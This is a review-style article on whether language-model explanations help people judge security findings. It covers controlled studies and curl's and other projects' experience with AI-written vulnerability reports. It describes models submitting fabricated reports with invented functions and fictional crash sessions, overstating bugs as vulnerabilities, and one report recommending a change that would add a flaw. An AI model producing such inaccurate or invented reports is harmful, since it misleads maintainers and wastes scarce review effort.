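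Researchers have to count accepted real findings and accepted false ones separately. Suppose an auditor reviews 100 findings, half of them real, and accepts 35 real and 20 false ones without explanations, but 45 real and 30 false ones with them. The auditor makes 65 right decisions both times, counting false findings rejected as well as real ones accepted. In this invented case, the explanations made the auditor more trusting but no better at telling real findings from false ones.

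Ratings can't replace these measures. In *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people grade a model's explanations of flaws in a public collection of C and C++ code. The graders found 96.7% of the explanations clear and 82.7% actionable, but only 57.4% accurate. People also misjudge their own work. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants wrote security code with or without an AI assistant. Most were confident that their code was secure, but none of it was fully secure.

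### Developers judging security findings

Very few published experiments compare how people judge security findings with and without a model's explanation. The closest is a small preliminary study in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Twenty students and professionals looked at screenshots of reported flaws in Java code and decided whether each was real. They saw an explanation by GPT-4 for half the findings and the ordinary display of Qodana, a conventional analyser, for the other half.

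| Group (ten people each) | Right with GPT-4's explanations | Right with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Saw GPT-4's explanations first | 52% | 56% |
| Saw Qodana first | 30% | 24% |

The average across both groups was 41% with the explanations and 40% without. Yet participants rated the explanations clearer (4.45 versus 3.45 on a six-point scale), and 13 of the 20 preferred them.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the large gap between the groups to the order in which people saw the tools, but each group had only ten people, so one may simply have been more skilled. If people could only answer "real" or "not real", guessing would have scored about 50%, so the task may have been too hard to reveal a benefit.

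The explanations also sometimes described false positives as real vulnerabilities. This could cancel out their benefits, because text that helps a developer accept real findings could also make false ones harder to reject. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem in the first full version of the tool. Four security trainers considered 90% of that version's explanations accurate, but the researchers had noticed that explanations of false positives still implied that the code had a flaw.

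The second experiment by Johnson and colleagues was more realistic, but it compared two versions of a tool, both with model explanations. The older version wrote each explanation from a single prompt. In the redesigned version, an agent first read the analyser's rule and the relevant code, and the display linked the explanation to the data's path. Twenty-four participants had 15 minutes with each version to judge up to five findings in an unpublished Java application and propose fixes.

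| Outcome | Older version | Redesigned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions about findings | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Correct fixes proposed for real flaws | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Minutes per finding | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

(A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

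Only the usability score passed that threshold. According to the abstract, the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the redesigned version, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so the data are also compatible with no improvement. The effect on fixes is still worth testing in a larger trial, because proposing a fix comes closer than the other measures to testing whether someone has found the root cause.

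The accuracy result is uninformative, as the researchers say. Participants made only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, and one set of findings was harder than the other. Participants were right 41% of the time on the harder set and 64% on the easier one, a larger difference than the one between the tools. Fourteen of the 24 participants had never used a static analysis tool, so the results may not apply to professional auditors.

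*Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024) reports a much larger benefit. Eleven people with industry experience looked for flaws using CodeGuardian, an editor extension that runs GPT-4 models, while another eleven could use only web search and their own knowledge. Each person examined six short pieces of code, including one with an out-of-bounds read, and named the flaw if there was one. The median score was 100% with the tool and 33% without it. People with the tool took about 10 minutes in total, compared with 25 for the others.

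The CodeGuardian experiment mostly measures how much a correct verdict helps people. The tool names the weakness type, which was also the answer participants had to give. They judged six pieces of code, only one of which was safe. The typical user of the tool got all six right, so the tool was presumably right nearly every time, and the experiment couldn't show whether people would catch its mistakes.

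A larger experiment tested patches instead of findings. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Participants valued correctness, but also favoured patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw. Some switched to the other patch after being told that a person had written it, although models had written all the patches. Both patches in every pair compiled and passed the relevant tests, so the experiment is better evidence of people's preferences than of their ability to spot a bad repair.

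No published experiment appears to have given auditors the same findings with and without a working exploit example.

### When people cannot check the answer

Research on other tasks separates the effects of different explanations more clearly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and could follow the science, but they mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

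| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

People were best at detecting wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against an answer. Seeing only an argument for the answer, which is closest to what usually accompanies a security finding, made them slightly worse at this than seeing no explanation.

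Palod and colleagues draw stronger conclusions than their figures support. People who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is what a helpful explanation should achieve, yet the researchers write that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other conditions, yet they write that traces and one-sided arguments increased it.

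The advantage of two-sided arguments is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with people accepting 45 wrong answers out of 96 when they saw two-sided arguments, and 52 out of 96 when they saw the answer alone. A difference of seven could easily be chance.

Their results on perceived helpfulness give another reason to be cautious about ratings. When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were right, compared with 67% when they called the trace unhelpful. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) suggests why security readers might make a similar mistake: good writing in a vulnerability report used to be a sign of careful analysis, but models can now imitate such writing.

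The exam study differs from a code audit because the researchers deliberately chose people who couldn't check the answers, whereas an auditor can open the code. The results are most relevant to auditors who trust most explanations without checking them. They also may not apply to experts. Among people who said they already knew the solution, 80% of judgments were right with the answer alone and 62% with arguments for and against, though these groups were probably small.

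### When checking is cheaper than solving

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it as a choice about effort. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will often do that unless checking is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences. On this theory, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem. If it only sounds convincing, people may accept more answers, including wrong ones.

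The researchers tested this by asking people which exit a maze's path led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, perhaps because people could solve those without much help.

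In the second experiment, some participants got the same route in words ("left, left, up"). The written directions did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation, even in the largest mazes. They contained the same information as the highlighted line but took more work to follow. In a later experiment, people also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a similar argument from earlier research. They list 29 comparisons of people working with AI advice. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a benefit that clearly came from the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, which could make the pattern look neater than it is.

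They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether someone can use it to verify the answer. This supports using an explanation as an argument about the code, but not as a report on the model's reasoning.

Errors were unusually easy to see in the maze experiments because the AI's highlighted route went through a wall whenever it suggested the wrong exit. Wrong explanations of code are usually harder to catch, so explanations may help less with security findings than the highlighted routes did in the mazes.

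### Phishing analysts and an agent's verdicts

The largest experiment with security professionals concerns suspicious emails. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used 167 analysts to test a product made by Microsoft, Bono's employer. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening harmful files.

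| Group | Order of emails | Information from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control (52 analysts) | Random | None |
| Blind (59 analysts) | Emails the agent called malicious came first | None |
| Aware (56 analysts) | Same as Blind | Verdict, short rationale and typical accuracy |

Bono reports that the agent let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Analysts in all groups judged every email, so this figure is a calculation of what would happen if they reviewed only the emails the agent flagged and let it close the rest. The calculation also assumes the agent makes no mistakes. If 80% of its alarms were right and it caught 80% of malicious emails, the figure would be 5.0.

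About 83% of the 6.5-fold gain came from skipping emails that the agent called harmless, and 17% from showing analysts its verdicts and rationales. The 83% is also an effect of the verdicts, because they determined which emails to skip. The rationales may account for anything from none of the 17% to nearly all of it, because no group saw the verdicts without them. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the rationale was in a separate text file that some analysts may never have opened. The design therefore cannot establish Bono's claim that explanations were a significant driver of efficiency.

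Bono tested whether analysts would catch the agent's mistakes by putting one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious in each queue. The false rationales for these labels didn't obviously conflict with the emails.

| Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who gave the same answer | Control analysts who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
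| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Seeing a "malicious" verdict made little difference. A "harmless" verdict made analysts more likely to clear the email whether or not the verdict was right, and they missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. The order of the emails could explain some of this, because the emails the agent had cleared always came after the flagged ones in the Aware group but could appear anywhere in the Control group. Comparing Aware with Blind would remove this problem, but the main results compare these error rates only with Control.

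Accepting the agent's "harmless" verdicts was reasonable under the trial's scoring, which gave analysts four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. Of the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, 19 were, so accepting all 20 verdicts would earn 19 points, while an analyst who ignored the agent and performed like the Control group would earn about 15.7. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance this way, by whether it was the best strategy given what the person could know, rather than by how one case turned out.

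On the same figures, independent judgment would become the better strategy if catching an attack were worth more than about eight times as much as clearing a harmless email. The ratio could easily be higher for vulnerabilities in widely used software.

### A line number, a path or a runnable example

If the theory applies to audits, the best explanation is the one that makes the finding easiest to check. A line number sometimes does this. For example, an auditor can confirm in seconds a model's claim that the check in MITRE's array function has no lower limit, if the explanation includes the check's location.

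In the report on `get_conn_text`, the auditor could confirm just as quickly that `sprintf` doesn't check bounds, but that fact doesn't lead to the flaw. If the auditor then worked out that this call was safe, they might close the ticket and reject a real finding. Fok and Weld describe this risk for any answer that is right for the wrong reason. An auditor who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

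A path through the code is closer to the highlighted maze route, especially if each step links to the line it describes. In the second experiment by Johnson and colleagues, usage records for the redesigned version covered 16 participants, and 11 of them used such links, 106 times in total. In interviews, participants said that the path and the notes beside the code made findings easier to locate and understand, but that their trust in a verdict came from reading the code themselves. Ratings of trust barely differed between the versions, which is a reasonable outcome for an explanation meant to support checking.

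A paragraph that describes a value passing through six functions is more like the written maze directions, which didn't help. Links to the code would reduce the work of checking, but the auditor would still have to notice any condition that blocks the path. That condition may be in a function the explanation never mentions, whereas a wall in a maze is visible.

A runnable example can make checking even faster if the auditor already has the program built and ready to test, but setting up an unfamiliar project could take longer than reading a short function. A run can also confirm a bug but can't show that the code has none. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

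Quick checks should therefore help more with "vulnerable" verdicts than with "safe" ones. The phishing results fit this, since one bad link can confirm an attack, while clearing an email means ruling out every kind. However, Bono had also told the analysts that "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time and "malicious" ones 80%, which alone gave them reason to question the "malicious" ones more. Liu and Gao found a similar imbalance in models, which followed false assurances more than false alarms.

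A successful run might also increase over-reliance on the accompanying explanation, since someone who has watched a program crash may accept the model's account of the cause without reading it closely. Nobody appears to have tested this. In *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), maintainers accepted nearly all the reports they had ruled on from a batch of 53 that included a small crash-triggering example, but the study had no comparison group without examples.

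### Designs that would separate the effects

Johnson and colleagues propose testing each of their two interfaces with each of their two ways of generating explanations, which would show whether the explanations' content or their presentation made the difference. They also suggest longer sessions or fewer findings, so that each person makes enough decisions to measure accuracy.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan a repair trial in which 60 freelance developers will each fix two Python programs by hand and two with a model's help. Hidden tests will check whether each patch also stops attacks that the visible tests don't cover. The researchers will record time, security and perceived helpfulness separately because they expect developers to work faster with the model and find it helpful, but write less secure patches. In a pilot with eight PhD students, two of the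 16 manual submissions passed the visible functional tests but failed a security test, and none of the 16 assisted submissions did. This is the opposite of the security effect they expect, but the sample is far too small to settle the question.

The exam and phishing studies supply other parts of the design. Palod and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers and included a group that saw only the answer, which separates the effect of the answer from that of the accompanying text. Bono's Blind group separates the effect of case order from that of the information given about each case. None of these designs includes a group that receives a runnable exploit, and nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a group.

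## What software maintainers have found when handling AI-written reports

Open-source maintainers now assess model-written findings about their own code every day, and some publish the results. The fullest record comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks that has many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote about the reports the project received throughout 2026.

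### From invented crashes to real bugs

curl used to run a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. When reporters began using language models, some of them submitted findings with nothing behind them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, takes one apart. The function it blamed did not exist. It included a debugger session that showed a crash and the contents of the processor's registers, but the crash doesn't happen and the session was fiction.

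It is easy to show that a function cited in a report doesn't exist, but someone still has to check every report. By mid-2025, about 20% of the bug reports sent to curl were "AI slop" and only about 5% were legitimate, according to slides from GitHub, the code-hosting site. The other three quarters were apparently neither, so slop made up only some of the reports that weren't legitimate.

LWN, a Linux news site, lists several remedies that Stenberg tried. A form that made reporters declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. On 1 February 2026, curl ended the bounty. It also moved its reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without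 paying for reports.

From then on the reports were much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop had stopped being a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, which matched or slightly exceeded the rate before AI. Almost every reporter used AI to some extent. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post that Willison quotes in *The pressure* (2026).

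Ending the payments may have driven away people who submitted whatever a model gave them. But when Stenberg asked informally on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all recently changed their reward rules, so better models probably explain more of the improvement.

### Forty-five reports in one email

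On 5 November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, the service that had sent 372 to radare2. The scanner sends model-written reports to projects that opt in, without anyone reviewing them first, as Kovacs explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026). Each of curl's reports came with a reproducer, the maintainers' usual word for an exploit example, and many included a patch. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial decisions:

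| Decision | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a security problem in only five (11%). Stenberg concludes that the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

The 11% is lower than the 15–16% from the spring, but on 45 reports the difference is about two vulnerabilities. curl had also raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities since then. The share of ordinary bugs differs more clearly, at 80% compared with about 43% in vulnerability reports from earlier in 2026.

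The completely wrong report flagged correct code and recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who trusted the explanation and merged the change would have made curl less safe.

These results also help interpret the radare2 case, where the maintainer spotted no false positives, because they show how much that count depends on the definition. Nearly all of curl's reports described real bugs, but about nine in ten were false positives if a report must also identify a security threat.

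### Technically right and wrong about security

In 2025, a maintainer reading a polished report had to work out whether its claims were true. Stenberg's slides describe current reports as "technically correct" but "often wrong about security". Even when the explanation is right about the code and the reproducer works, the maintainer still has to decide whether the bug could harm anyone.

Stenberg describes two common kinds of report that fail this test. In one, a model combines curl's options in a sequence that no real application is likely to use. In the other, the unexpected behaviour happens every time, so a developer whose application triggered it would notice immediately. Reporters also often describe behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions or warns against.

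Some real vulnerabilities look just as obscure. A website can ask curl to store a cookie, a small piece of data that curl sends back on later visits. A site at example.co.uk must not set a cookie for the whole of co.uk, because curl would then send it to unrelated sites. curl checks for this using a list of shared domains, but a dot at the end of the address bypassed the check. The bug didn't cause a crash, but one site could use it to influence what curl sends to others, and curl's maintainers treated it as a vulnerability and gave it a CVE number.

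To tell these cases apart, maintainers need to know how people use curl, which the function's source code may not show. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick. The team can reject a report about an invented function at the first check, but when an accurate report passes the easy checks, they still have to work out who could be harmed.

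The explanations add to maintainers' work. Stenberg complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines, often with repetition, and he finds that people still write much better ones. A few of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the long report and write the fix.

The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and it is low compared with curl's experience.

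A good reproducer can speed up part of this work. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free that OSS Scanner had found in curl's upload code. In the worst case, a malicious server could run its own code on the user's machine. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the bug, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours. The team still had to judge the severity, and chose "high" rather than "critical" because an attack depends on many conditions, including a memory layout that varies between systems, and would most likely just crash the program.

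### Checking findings before maintainers see them

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have tried doing more of the assessment before sending reports to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, a post on GitHub's blog, that the companies' Codename MDASH pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

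The process had several stages, as described in 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the confirmed problem and the suggested fix.

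By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of those fixes had appeared in official releases. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report before starting on a fix used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that reports with checked suggestions made the work much more efficient.

These figures come from companies describing their own system, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside them. Only the 55 reports are known to have led to fixes. The other 44 may still be waiting for attention, or maintainers may have rejected some of them. The discarded findings don't give an error rate for the model either, because many of them were duplicates.

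It is also unclear how much time the checking took. 商傳媒 reports that the team spent about two days per project on it. If that means two working days in total, each finished report took about an hour of work. If all seven researchers worked full time for both days, each took nearly seven hours. Either way, Microsoft's staff did part of the work that maintainers were spared, and someone has to keep paying for it.

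Microsoft has published a second record, on the Linux kernel, in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). The 59 reports led to 33 CVEs (56%) and 38 merged fixes, and eight working demonstrations showed that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine. The demonstrations are strong evidence that those flaws matter. The CVE count is weaker evidence, because the kernel project gives CVE numbers to a wide range of fixes that might affect security, while curl has been getting stricter. The 56% for the kernel and the 11% for curl therefore don't show that MDASH is five times as accurate as OSS Scanner.

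Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a running count of the company's own reports to open-source projects, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, with 466 fixes merged and 213 more proposed. It labels another 1,357 "reported + confirmed", but that number seems to include every report without a fix, whether or not a maintainer has confirmed it. The three smaller numbers add up to exactly 2,036, and the total includes reports closed during assessment. The 1,357 may therefore not mean that maintainers confirmed 67% of the reports.

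### Whether outside reports still help

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that projects no longer owe vulnerability reports special treatment. He says reporters used to offer insight that maintainers lacked, and confidentiality while the maintainers prepared a fix. Now maintainers and attackers can both run a model that finds much the same flaws. The bottleneck is deciding which findings are real, and Valsorda thinks outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. On this view, reading a security inbox is about as productive as reading a model's raw output.

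curl's experience partly supports this. Several people run the same tools and send in the same bugs, and Stenberg thinks that someone else would probably have reported the scanner's 45 findings if Anthropic hadn't. Assessment capacity is also scarce elsewhere. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites 88,601 new CVEs in 2026 by 29 October, up 125% on the year before, and notes that mostly unpaid volunteers assess the reports on open-source projects.

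But the report of the serious flaw in September also came from outside the project, after curl had added AI code analysers and AI reviews of its own. Outsiders may have better models or more computing time than a volunteer project. Maintainers can also run a reproducer themselves, so a stranger who supplies one can contribute to the assessment without having to be trusted. Valsorda's argument is stronger for severity, because a stranger can't easily supply a trustworthy judgment of it.

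Stenberg disagrees with people who tell curl to ignore AI-written reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities and ignoring those would leave users exposed. Paying customers also rely on secure releases. He says dismissing every minor vulnerability wouldn't work either, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and someone else could assign the CVE number that curl had refused.

curl did stop accepting reports for the whole of July 2026. Valsorda had thought this went too far, but admitted while writing the essay to having no argument that handling reports was the best way to protect users. Stenberg calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers caught up on other work and no emergency arose. One quiet month is weak evidence that pausing is safe, though, and Stenberg acknowledged afterwards that nobody yet knew if attackers had benefited.

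### What projects ask reporters to supply

Stenberg has also published advice on how to write a good report, based on more than a thousand that curl has received.

| What the reporter should supply | How it makes checking easier |
|---|---|
| A short opening paragraph, written by a person, on the problem and the harm it causes | The maintainer learns at once what to assess, and a reporter who can't write it probably doesn't understand the flaw |
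| A self-contained reproducer | The maintainer can watch the bug happen, then turn the example into a test for the fix |
| A suggested patch | It shows what the reporter thinks is wrong, even if it needs more work |
| The version tested, and the earliest one affected | The maintainer can examine the same code and tell users which versions to replace |
| A check of the documentation | It weeds out reports of behaviour that the project already documents |
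| Answers to later questions | The maintainer can resolve gaps without reconstructing the reporter's work |

A model can also write a report's opening paragraph, so the paragraph doesn't prove that anyone understood the flaw. It still helps, because it states a specific harm that the maintainer can accept or reject. Answers to follow-up questions may be the hardest thing for maintainers to get. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) says that many reporters now lack the knowledge to provide them.

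AI-written patches are useful, but less so for complex flaws. Wheeler's current OpenSSF guide for developers and vulnerability researchers says AI can be especially good at fixes confined to a few neighbouring lines once someone has told it what needs fixing. Models are weaker where a fix depends on local context. The guide also cites 1Password's argument that judging a patch for a complex flaw can take at least as much understanding as writing one. If so, a supplied patch for such a flaw saves little work. Stenberg is more positive and thinks a patch that gets 80% of the way is still valuable.

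Some policies also require reporters to disclose their use of AI. curl introduced such a rule after a fake report, and the telecoms company Swisscom followed, according to Socket's *OSS Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs*. Disclosure gives a maintainer nothing to check against the code, and people soon stopped answering curl's form honestly. Swisscom also expects reporters to validate their claims before submitting them, which is much more useful. Stenberg now says it rarely matters how someone found a bug.

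Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to submit low- and medium-severity problems publicly, so that anyone can help assess them and review the fixes. Over 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg accepts that the change gives attackers slightly more time and doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work.

### What the records cannot show

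Every report in these records came with an explanation, so there are no similar reports without one to compare them with. If the ImageMagick maintainer worked faster, it might have been because of the explanation, the suggested fix or knowing that a person had already checked the problem. Stenberg's comments favour reproducers over long explanations, but they are about the effort of reading, and the team might have made worse decisions without the explanations.

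The records also have no independent check on the maintainers' verdicts. curl's maintainers could have misjudged some of the 36 bugs they classed as ordinary, though they know their code better than almost anyone. Overloaded projects also have a reason to reject reports. Neil (2026), another open-source maintainer, finds recent vulnerability reports obviously AI-generated and has become far more selective about their severity, sometimes declining to issue a CVE. If maintainers raise their standards, the confirmation rate falls even when the reports stay the same.

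People send maintainers reports of problems, so field records contain almost nothing about the flaws that models missed or the explanations models gave for calling code safe. Those explanations are the hardest for an auditor to check.

curl's public tracker could still support better studies. It contains the 45 scanner reports together with the maintainers' decisions, so a researcher could read each explanation and grade its root cause against the eventual fix. To measure whether explanations help, a scanning service could randomly choose half of a project's reports and send only the location and the reproducer at first, with the explanation available on request. The project would record the time each decision took, and reviewers who didn't know which version the maintainers had seen would judge whether they decided correctly.
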